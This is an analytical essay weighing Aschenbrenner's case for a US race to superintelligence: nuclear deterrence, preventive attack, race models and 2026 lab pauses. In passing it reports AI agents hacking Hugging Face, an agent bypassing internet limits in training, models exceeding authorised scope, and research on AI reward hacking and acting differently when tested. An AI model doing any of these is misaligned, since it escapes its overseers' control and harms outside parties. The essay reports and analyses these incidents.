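An attacker can't rehearse such a hack on the real target without risking discovery. The defender can disconnect its most important systems and use its own AI, only months behind the attacker's, to find and repair flaws. Repairs take time, so a surprise attack might still blind an army for hours or days. The attacker would then need conventional forces in position to exploit the confusion. Drones have to be built and brought into the country. A disease takes days or weeks to spread, while a government can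 launch missiles in minutes.

A lead of months could decide a battle or a short local war. A hack could end a nuclear power's ability to fight only if it also prevented retaliation.

### Disarming a nuclear power

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, which Nikita Lalwani describes in an interview with Rodriguez as the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating strike. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could eliminate this capability. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage the weapons, and cheap interceptors would stop any that were left.

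Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes a more detailed case. A successful attacker would have to do all of the following:

- keep the enemy from launching as soon as its sensors detect the attack
- find and destroy submarines at sea within minutes
- find and destroy mobile launchers
- destroy the missile silos, whose positions it knows
- intercept the missiles that survive
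- overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons

Pimpale says these have been too expensive so far, not impossible. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and satellites with lasers might see one as deep as 200 meters in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow it. The radar satellites could also track mobile launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could attack surviving missiles. More accurate weapons could destroy silos with smaller explosions, so a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken the taboo.

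He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. His own evidence doesn't fully support this. At two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, 31 to 51 percent of spending goes on making and delivering the product, so if AI made research and administration free, costs would fall only two- to threefold. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and factory engineering. This is possible. He notes that a $100,000 navigation device may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components, though much of its price pays for testing.

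A tenfold saving might not be enough either. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor initially costs $10 million. Defense becomes cheaper than attack after the interceptor's cost falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold reduction would only make the interceptor cost the same as the missile.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon thinks AGI won't provide a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defense. Either would be enormously complex, and nobody can test the whole plan against a real opponent beforehand. For example, an attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each of five submarines has a 77 percent chance of destroying all five, and a single surviving submarine may carry many warheads.

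Missile defense has the same problem. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which defenders stopped a reported 99 percent. If n nuclear warheads survive a first strike and the defense stops each with probability p, then:

chance that none gets through = pⁿ

A defense with a 99 percent chance of stopping each warhead has a 37 percent chance of stopping all 100. To raise that to 90 percent, it would need a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each one. Firing five interceptors at each warhead, each with an 80 percent chance of success, would raise the chance of stopping all 100 to 97 percent. But this assumes that interceptors fail independently. A decoy that fools one may fool all five, in which case thousands more wouldn't help.

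The weaker side can also respond. Fearon lists decoys, unpredictable movements, disconnected computers and alternative ways to deliver a weapon. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* mentions coastal torpedoes, stealth bombers and bombs smuggled into the target country in advance. According to a RAND paper on AI and nuclear war, Russia has worked on one such weapon, Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could cross an ocean and avoid antisubmarine defenses. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also points out that missile defenses need only handle what survives the first attack, so the weaker side's countermeasures must protect enough weapons to overwhelm them.

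Pimpale replies that a country without comparable AI will pay more for each countermeasure than the leader pays to defeat it. That could be true over a decade, but it is much less likely over the one to three years in Aschenbrenner's comparison. The United States would need a fleet of underwater drones, a working shield and a large constellation of new radar satellites, and it plans to launch only the first of those satellites in 2028.

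Aschenbrenner says superintelligence might still find a method that nobody has thought of, and nobody can rule this out. But a government would have to risk its cities on an untried method working everywhere at once, and a rival could deter it just by keeping it unsure that the method would work. A country with a two-year lead might therefore win a conventional war on the scale of the Gulf War but still be unable to invade or disarm China.

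### Four years with the only bomb

The closest precedent for such a lead is the American nuclear monopoly. It lasted four years, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949, longer than any lead Aschenbrenner considers. During that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, supported the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. In 1946 it rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control.

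One reason is that the United States took years to build an arsenal after inventing the bomb. In the spring of 1947 it had only about a dozen bombs, none of them assembled, and by mid-1948 it had about 50. It had few aircraft that could carry them, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. American leaders were also unwilling to start another war, and their voters wanted the troops home. Spies then helped end the monopoly, since the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design.

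The American nuclear monopoly may have deterred Soviet attacks, and a superintelligence that could build its own factories would be a much greater advantage than 50 bombs. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions how far the comparison holds. Still, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner's argument requires the leader in AI to be both more able and more willing to use its advantage than the United States was.

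### What the rival does while it is behind

A trailing government that accepts Aschenbrenner's argument has a strong reason to act early. He concedes in a footnote that there would be a big incentive to disable the leader's clusters before the leader gains a physical advantage. In the main text he calls the initial incentives for first strikes "tremendous."

Pimpale also describes milder choices. The rival could build more missiles and submarines, put its forces on higher alert, interfere with the leader's chip supply or corrupt its training data. It could propose a treaty, though a leader that expects to win has little reason to sign. Attacks on data centers or researchers would be the most extreme choice and would probably start a war. He adds that interference works only before the leader has trained systems good enough to make it irrelevant.

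The rival's decision can be written as a rough inequality. Attacking pays if:

chance that the attack works × chance that the lead becomes decisive × loss if it does > cost of attacking

Suppose the rival thinks there is an even chance that the lead will become decisive and a 30 percent chance that an attack would prevent it. Attacking then makes sense only if the rival expects the harm to itself to be under 15 percent of what it would lose by submitting. Nuclear war would far exceed that limit, but covert sabotage may fall below it, particularly if the leading country can't prove who was responsible.

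Sabotage would have to be extensive, however. If the world's supply of AI chips doubles every year, new chips would replace those lost with the largest data center in less than a month. To set the leader back two years in chips, an attacker would have to destroy three-quarters of the leader's supply, which nobody could mistake for an accident. A lab that gathered its automated researchers in one well-guarded place to protect the weights from spies would be a much better target.

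Some strategists expect the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examines a proposal called "mutually assured AI malfunction," under which rivals would sabotage any country's aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI. If it worked, this would prevent any country from turning a lead into dominance, but the sabotage could be the first step toward war if it failed.

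Open war looks unlikely on the available analysis. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* applies the conditions that tempt states into preventive war to AGI. The version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes that the probability is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a country trying to keep a monopoly on AGI is more likely to attack than one trying to prevent a monopoly. Aschenbrenner's footnote is mainly about the trailing side, but by this finding the leader may be the greater danger. The leader would be attacking a country that didn't yet have AGI, and it might expect its own AI to limit the retaliation.

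These decisions depend on what governments believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that fear of a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. In RAND exercises that Predd, Chessen and Smith describe in *Infinite Potential* (2025), participants who thought that AGI would reward the first mover recommended a more aggressive response. Clark (2025) sees a problem for people who advise governments, writing in *Import AI 430* that telling officials how powerful AI may become could itself make war more likely. *Situational Awareness* is an example of such advice. Greater secrecy at the labs would add to the danger, since a rival that can't see how far behind it is may assume the worst.

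Katzke (2025) uses this to argue against racing. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, the race for it carries a high risk of war between great powers. A longer lead therefore improves the leader's forces but also gives the rival more reason to interfere before those forces are ready. The leader can reduce that incentive by hardening and dispersing its data centers, threatening retaliation, or reassuring the rival, the three approaches Mueller considers. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on resilience and on countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever reaches AGI first. Reassurance is the hardest approach to combine with Aschenbrenner's plan, because a rival will feel safe only if it believes its nuclear deterrent will survive,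 and Aschenbrenner wants a lead large enough to defeat that deterrent.

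## Why democracies should lead, and the case against racing

If a lead in AI could decide a war, it would matter a great deal who held it. Aschenbrenner thinks democracies must hold it, because a dictator with superintelligence might never lose power. That fear is reasonable if superintelligence is as powerful as he expects, but it doesn't by itself justify a race. Racing adds its own dangers, and the evidence that China is racing toward superintelligence is thin.

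### How a dictatorship could become permanent

Dictatorships end when soldiers refuse to shoot, when rivals stage a coup, when the population revolts, when the ruler dies without an agreed successor, or when a foreign army defeats them. Most of these threats exist because a ruler needs the cooperation of people who can refuse it. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would end that need. Millions of robots could police the country, and AI systems loyal to the ruler could use nearly perfect lie detectors to check every citizen for dissent. An army of obedient machines would never mutiny, and a ruler with a decisive military advantage wouldn't have to fear foreign armies.

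Succession is harder to eliminate, because the ruler would still die and his heirs might fight over who commands the machines. But the machines could also enforce his choice of successor.

A regime wouldn't have to be invulnerable to last a very long time. If its chance of falling in any year is h, then:

chance of lasting n years = (1 − h)ⁿ

A regime with a 3 percent chance of falling each year has about a 5 percent chance of lasting a century. If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.1 percent, the chance of lasting a century would rise to about 90 percent. These rates are invented, but they show that removing most of the usual threats to a regime would be nearly as bad as removing all of them.

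Permanence matters so much to Aschenbrenner because he values democracy for its ability to correct mistakes. Most past societies confidently accepted things that their descendants rejected, such as slavery. A permanent regime would preserve its errors even if its ruler meant well. This argument is stronger than claiming that American values are better, because it doesn't require the reader to share those values. It also counts against a permanent order imposed by Americans.

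Aschenbrenner fears the Chinese Communist Party in particular, citing its detention of a million Uyghurs, suppression of Hong Kong, mass surveillance and censorship, and threats against Taiwan. He adds that Chinese police have summoned the parents of students who protested abroad. He admits he doesn't know what the party intends. Its record is good evidence of how it would treat people under its rule, but weaker evidence that it would try to rule everyone else.

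### From fear of a Chinese victory to a race

Someone can accept all of this and still think racing is a mistake, because a race makes sense only if it prevents more danger than it creates.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example in which racing looks sensible. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 percent chance of keeping control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it instead, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Building carries a 10 percent risk of disaster and stopping carries a 20 percent risk, so a government that puts its own survival first will build.

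But Katzke and Futerman think a country has to get past three dangers to win such a race. It must avoid a war with its rivals, keep control of the system, and remain a democracy afterward:

chance of a good outcome = chance of no war × chance of control × chance that democracy survives

Suppose the chance of avoiding war is 95 percent and the chance that democracy survives is 90 percent. The chance of a good outcome is then 77 percent, so building carries a 23 percent risk of disaster, which is higher than the risk from stopping. But if the chance that China builds rises from 20 to 50 percent, building is again the safer choice. The example also starts at a point when the United States is sure to finish first. An earlier starting point would have to include the chance that the United States loses.

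Their main point is that the assumptions behind the race also make these dangers worse. War is one example, since the prospect of a decisive advantage gives a rival a reason to attack before the leader finishes. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this:

- The rival doesn't understand what is at stake. But then it isn't racing, and the leader doesn't need to race either.
- The leader hides its progress. That would be hard, because rivals can observe construction, electricity use and the movements of researchers.
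- The rival expects to win. But then the race must be close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

The same assumptions raise the risk of losing control. A system that could defeat every army would be especially dangerous if people lost control of it. It would also have to improve very quickly to get ahead of its rivals, which would leave little time to develop new safety methods.

Aschenbrenner accepts much of this. He expects today's methods of training AI on human ratings to fail for superintelligence, because people won't be able to judge its work. They couldn't tell, for instance, whether a million lines of code in a language the AI had invented contained a security hole. He thinks researchers can solve the problem, but the prospect of doing so during an intelligence explosion terrifies him. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum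 and Dung (2026) cite recent cases of AI systems knowingly breaking rules to earn rewards in training and behaving differently when they can tell they are being tested. They don't treat disaster as certain, but they think any analysis of the race that leaves out loss of control is badly incomplete.

Aschenbrenner answers that the United States should be so far ahead that it doesn't have to race. This is a fair reply to the charge that he wants a close contest. But the measured lead in 2026 was six to eight months, much less than the two years he considers healthy. A longer lead would also alarm the rival more. Katzke and Futerman point out that secrecy doesn't solve this, because the rival keeps up if its spying works and has more reason to use force if it doesn't.

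Critics of racing distinguish racing to superintelligence from keeping a general lead in technology. The United States could restrict chip exports and protect its labs without trying to reach superintelligence as fast as possible. Much of what Aschenbrenner recommends would be useful under that more modest policy too.

### How much trust restraint requires

Whether a country should hold back depends on what the other will do. Katzke and Futerman score the possible outcomes for two countries. Each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does best by making the same choice as the other. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

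If q is the chance that the rival holds back, these scores favor restraint when:

10q > 2q + 1 × (1 − q)

This is true whenever q is above 11 percent, so a country would need very little trust in its rival. But the scores are only illustrative, and other plausible scores give very different answers.

| Change to the scores | Chance of the rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2 | 50% |
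| Being the only one to hold back is worth −50 instead of 0 | 86% |
| The same, and racing against a rival brings a one-in-five chance of −50 | 84% |
| Racing alone is worth 12 instead of 2 | no chance is high enough |

If defeat means permanent rule by a dictator, it should score far below zero. A government would then have to be very confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, even though it would much prefer that both did. Aschenbrenner's argument about dictatorship supports his conclusion most strongly here. Katzke and Futerman think inspections could provide that confidence, while he thinks cheating would be too tempting.

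When racing alone is worth 12, a country would rather dominate than share the benefits of restraint. Katzke and Futerman rule this out by assuming that governments want security above all. Aschenbrenner doubts that China does, since he says it seeks a world order centered on itself. Chinese officials could have the same doubt about the United States. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of using AI to achieve military superiority and an "eternal 1991," a phrase that Katzke and Futerman quote.

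Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. That is possible under most of the scores above, but only if each country believes the other will comply.

### Warnings that help to start a race

Some critics say Aschenbrenner is helping to create the race he predicts. They draw on securitization theory, in which an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the audience agrees. Governments can then take measures that ordinary politics wouldn't allow, such as detention without trial or a secret weapons program.

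The political scientist Nathan Sears applied this theory to dangers that threaten all of humanity, including nuclear weapons and climate change. He found that when great powers see such a danger mainly as a question of national survival, they tend to fail to deal with it, because each tries harder to beat its rivals than to reduce the danger. The critics place Aschenbrenner in the tradition of treating such dangers as a question of national survival, since he writes that "the United States must win."

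Aschenbrenner says his forecast of a government AI project mainly describes what will happen. But his historical example shows that a warning can change events. Leo Szilard drafted Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, and the letter led to the first government committee on uranium. In November 2024, five months after the essays appeared, a congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. There is no evidence that the commission got the idea from him, and the United States had already been restricting chip sales to China since 2022.

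The objection doesn't show that Aschenbrenner is wrong, because an accurate warning can also influence people. If AI is about to become a decisive weapon, governments will probably notice without his help. Sears's cases also include partial successes, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States promoted that treaty while keeping its own arsenal, and Aschenbrenner wants it to do something similar with superintelligence.

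The objection matters most if China isn't racing yet, because American alarm could prompt it to start. Governments have misjudged rivals before. Around 1960 many Americans believed the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, when the reverse was true.

### What China appears to be doing

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits that judgment, since it is mainly about spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. It calls for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

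In 2026 Beijing refused most of the approved H200 chips, even though China was very short of computing power. That refusal is better evidence of what Beijing expects than any plan. If it had expected superintelligence to settle the balance of power within a few years, it would probably have taken every chip it could get. A government preparing for a longer contest might reasonably put independence from American suppliers first.

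Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that the company's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. The distillation that American agencies allege is weaker evidence of ambition, because a company that only wanted to sell a competitive chatbot would have the same reason to copy.

Aschenbrenner expects the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" as AI starts to automate software engineering and AI companies become enormously valuable. He doesn't claim that China was already making an all-out effort in 2024. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 can't refute a forecast about a later change of policy, and outsiders might miss a secret program. But the evidence does mean that the United States isn't yet responding to a known all-out effort by China. Preparing for one is sensible if the preparations don't provoke it. Better security at the labs carries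 little risk of that, far less than a public campaign for military dominance.

### Who would control an American superintelligence

A system that could defeat any foreign army could also defeat domestic opposition. Katzke and Futerman argue that it would make a coup much easier for whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services. They want such a system to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, as a soldier should refuse an illegal command. A race would leave little time to work out how to do that, and a secret project would keep the public out of that decision.

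Aschenbrenner sees the danger of government control, but he thinks private companies are the greater threat. If a private lab built superintelligence, he considers it plausible that its chief executive could overthrow the US government. The executive wouldn't need the employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. Aschenbrenner prefers government control because American courts, elections and military traditions have restrained the state for centuries. He points out that the US military could already seize power but hasn't. He would also have the Senate confirm the government project's key officials, since the Manhattan Project was hidden from Congress and even from the vice president. He hopes that democratic allies would act as a further check.

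Some of the restraints Aschenbrenner relies on in the United States depend on people who can refuse orders, such as generals who won't follow illegal ones. But his case against dictators is that machines will replace soldiers who might disobey, and an obedient robot army would free a president from the same restraint. Courts and Congress would also be weaker, because both rely on officials to carry out their decisions. If he is right about dictators, he can't assume that the old protections will keep working in the United States.

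The United States is still better placed than China to keep superintelligence under democratic control, because it has what China lacks: opposition parties, independent courts and a free press that could demand safeguards before anyone built it. If an American project had a 70 percent chance of staying under democratic control, that would be far better than a dictatorship's chance. But secrecy and haste would both reduce that chance, and with it the benefit of winning the race.

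### The forecast of a government project

Aschenbrenner predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, which he calls The Project. In his account, officials in Washington become seriously alarmed around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after AI has hacked critical systems by itself. The leading labs then "voluntarily" merge, a few hundred researchers move to a secure site, and Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power. He doesn't insist on nationalization, and says the government could work with the labs much as the Pentagon works with Boeing.

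Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that AI would cause alarm. In July 2026 OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that voters were pressing lawmakers to curb or slow AI, partly because of such incidents. But he expected the fear to produce a crash program, and much of the pressure was for restraint.

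The government's response has also been much milder than Aschenbrenner predicted. At the end of September, leading AI companies signed a White House accord promising to police themselves. President Trump called it "morally binding." The labs acted voluntarily, as Aschenbrenner expected, but kept control of their own work.

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A few days earlier, he had ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence," according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, so the name is weak evidence that the force resembles The Project. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the force won't be an AI research laboratory. It has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. Fortune's *Trump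 names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the force will consult consumers, religious organizations and companies.

Some details fit the forecast. An intelligence chief is in charge of the force, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer is among its other leaders. Clayton said "the risk of not being first is high," which is close to Aschenbrenner's view. But according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the force will recommend ways to strengthen the federal response to AI incidents under existing authorities. Neither the accord nor the force merges the labs or puts their models under government control.

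The forecast could still come true. Roosevelt's government formed its uranium committee in October 1939 and began a full-scale bomb program 26 months later, in December 1941. The same interval from October 2026 ends in December 2028, at the end of the period Aschenbrenner gave. On a generous reading, the forecast could also count as correct if the government did little more than sign large defense contracts, since he predicted only "some form" of project. But if it requires a merged effort under government direction, the measures announced by October 2026 showed no sign of one. The first frightening demonstrations had led to self-regulation and a task force, which is evidence against his view that a government takeover is inevitable.

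### What the conclusion needs besides growth

Even a reader who accepts everything Aschenbrenner says about the speed of AI progress must accept several political claims before concluding that the United States should race:

- China would probably use superintelligence to dominate other countries or to make its own regime permanent.
- China will try to build it even if the United States holds back, or no inspection could give Washington enough confidence that it won't.
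- An American superintelligence would probably remain under democratic control, although it would weaken the human restraints that democracy now depends on.
- Racing would reduce the risk of Chinese dominance by more than it would increase the risks of war, loss of control and dictatorship at home.

The second claim has the least support in the public evidence, and the third is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's own account of how dictators would use AI. The fourth depends on the other three and on how much a lead would improve safety. A reader who rejects the fourth claim can still support tighter security and limits on chip exports.

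## Using the lead as time for safety

Aschenbrenner argues that if the United States had a two-year lead, it should spend perhaps six months making sure its AI systems were under control, then offer China and other rivals a deal once they knew they had lost. The same six-month pause would use up most or all of the six-to-eight-month lead measured in 2026.

### What the six months would be for

Aschenbrenner expects labs to control the first automated researchers with several imperfect methods. People can often judge work they couldn't do themselves, and AI assistants can point out errors that people would miss. Researchers can also study whether a model that is honest about problems people can check stays honest about problems they can't. He also hopes for an AI lie detector that looks for signs of deception inside the network. If these methods make the first systems trustworthy, millions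 of copies of those systems could work out how to control the smarter ones that follow.

Aschenbrenner wants extremely high confidence in these safety methods before each further order of magnitude of progress, and he gives six months as an example of how long that might take. The lead could also be used to build defenses against a newly invented weapon or to give officials time to think.

If automated safety research ran at ten times the normal pace, six months of it would equal five years of research at the normal pace. Aschenbrenner worries that it would run slower than that, because a lab can measure gains in a model's capability much more easily than gains in its safety. At three times the normal pace, six months would equal only a year and a half. The lab would also have to use AI systems to check their own trustworthiness before it had established that it could trust them.

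A lab can use its lead for safety without stopping development, by moving some computing power from making models more capable to making them safe. If it moved half, and research speed were proportional to computing power, a one-year intelligence explosion would take two years, using up twelve months of the lead. If research responds as weakly to effort as Aschenbrenner's own figures imply, the explosion would take only about six weeks longer. He adds that monitoring the AI researchers might take as much computing power as running them.

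### The arithmetic of a stop

A six-month stop would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, but it is three times as long as a two-month lead. How much of its capability advantage the leader loses depends on whether the follower has automated its own research by then. The table uses the same illustrative pace as before, 0.5 OOMs a year with human researchers and 5 OOMs a year with automated ones. It assumes that the leader stops six months into its intelligence explosion and that the follower never stops.

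| Lead before the stop | Lead after the stop | Gap when the stop begins | Gap when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 months | 3.25 OOMs | 3 OOMs |
| 7 months | 1 month | 2.5 OOMs | 0.4 OOMs |
| 2 months | 4 months behind | 0.8 OOMs | 1.7 OOMs behind |

With a two-year lead, the leader loses very little of its lead during a six-month stop, because the follower is still working at human speed throughout. With a seven-month lead, the follower automates its research one month into the stop and closes most of the gap in the other five. Aschenbrenner is therefore right that a long lead and a short one are very different situations, but the lead in 2026 is much closer to seven months than to two years.

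### When a lead is a safety margin

A lead is useful for safety only if the leader knows how long it is, expects it to last, has no domestic competitor closer behind, notices the danger in time and then decides to stop. If each condition had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, all five would hold about a third of the time.

The size of the lead is hard to know because published estimates cover only released models and differ by months. A leader that thought it was eight months ahead but was only four months ahead would be in second place after a six-month pause. The lead could also disappear during the pause. Aschenbrenner imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months just as they learn that China has stolen the weights.

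Competitors at home may be a bigger problem than China. OpenAI had the top model on Epoch AI's index in the early autumn of 2025, lost first place to Google that November and regained it by the following April. A lab in that position has almost no lead of its own to use for safety work, however far behind China is. Aschenbrenner says that Western labs would have to coordinate to use the lead this way, which is one reason he expects a government project.

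A lab can miss the danger, as OpenAI did in July 2026. Its agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI worked out only on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). At ten times the normal pace of research, a lab would make three months of progress in the nine days between the start of the attack and that discovery.

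### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, model how much safety competing teams would choose. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

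Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team is ahead of the next by Δ. The second team can win only by being less safe than the leader by at least Δ, which gives it a payoff of at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to compete as long as the leader's safety is no higher than:

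s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

How much safety a lead allows depends on how much time a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. If full precautions take six months and enmity is 1, a two-month lead allows a safety level of one-third, so the chance of disaster is 67 percent. A seven-month lead allows full precautions. If they take a year, the same seven-month lead leaves a 42 percent chance of disaster. Lower enmity has the same effect as a longer lead. With an enmity of 0.5, a three-month lead is enough for precautions that take six months.

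This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that safety depends on the size of the lead. It doesn't support a two-year target in particular, because in the model any lead beyond what full precautions use up adds no safety. Δ is the distance to the nearest competitor, which for an American lab is usually another American lab.

The overall risk also depends on the number of teams and what they know. Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for this risk, which produce these figures when µ = 2, meaning that teams can differ in capability by up to twice as much as a team would gain by dropping all precautions.

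| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, more information usually makes a disaster more likely. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and two teams that know they are close both have a reason to take fewer precautions. Teams that know nothing can't tell when a gamble would help. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if the teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. With µ = 0.5 and two teams at enmity 0.5, for example, the risk of disaster is 67 percent instead of 78 percent.

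Extra teams usually increase the risk, which favors merging the American labs, as Aschenbrenner expects the government to do. The result about information seems to favor secrecy, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need. Aschenbrenner's plan also requires the leader to know that it is well ahead, and that kind of knowledge is dangerous if the race is close. Both sides gain some of it from every published estimate of China's lag.

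In this very simple model, each team draws its capability once, nobody steals anything, and the loser can't start a war. The model also assumes that everyone understands the risk, so a team that thought disaster was unlikely would take fewer precautions than these figures suggest.

### What the labs did in 2026

In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that no lab had shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Labs have done better since then, but their sacrifices are still far smaller than a six-month pause.

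Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to Aschenbrenner's prediction that a company with no margin keeps going, although an American competitor can remove that margin as easily as a Chinese one.

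The labs did stop some work that summer. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until August 28, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

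Then, on September 20, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

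The companies gave up some speed for safety when they paused, which disproves the claim that labs never will. But they paused after their systems had misbehaved, and OpenAI's August pause was a thirteenth as long as the one Aschenbrenner has in mind. Competitors didn't wait; Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September incident.

Dario Amodei addressed this problem in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for independent evaluators inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the essay and promised to match that step, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Evaluators inside a lab could help it notice danger earlier. But only coordination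 between companies and cooperation between countries would keep a competitor from using the pause to get ahead, and no company can take those steps alone.

### What the government wants the lead for

The Trump administration treats the lead as something to extend. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence.

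After the summit, he said that he and Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes," but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, also quotes him as saying that the United States leads "by a lot" and that "whoever wins SI [super intelligence] wins." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models is for American labs to stay at the frontier.

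A president who believes that the lead is large and that winning matters most has little reason to use any of that lead for safety. Some members of Congress disagree, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA. But Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the project's leaders choosing to give up part of their lead by delaying, and nothing the administration did in 2026 suggests that it would do so.

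### Whether a treaty could hold

If both countries slowed down together, the one ahead could keep its lead. Aschenbrenner considers a treaty to do this fanciful because of the risk of "breakout", in which one side could too easily restart in secret and gain a decisive advantage before the other noticed. He contrasts this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, when the superpowers made deep cuts but kept thousands of warheads each, so a cheater who built a few more would have gained nothing. A world with no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because the first country to build some would dominate the rest. He thinks an agreement to stop short of superintelligence would be unstable in the same way.

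The danger of breakout depends on how fast the cheater advances compared with how fast inspectors can catch it. At the tenfold pace, a cheater gains 0.4 OOMs a month. If inspectors took three months to catch it, it would be ahead by a factor of 18, and in just over seven months its lead would reach 3 OOMs. At three times the normal pace, three months of cheating would put it ahead by a factor of only 2.4, and a 3-OOM lead would take two years. The treaty argument therefore depends on the same fast explosion as the military argument. It also assumes that a 3-OOM lead would be decisive. If a nuclear deterrent could survive such a lead, the cheater would gain much less, and the other side would have time to respond.

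Inspectors could start with the chips. Governments could monitor shipments, count inventories and require location tracking on chips. Strategists have proposed these measures to keep AI chips away from terrorists and rogue states, but the measures would also help enforce a treaty. Large data centers are hard to hide, too.

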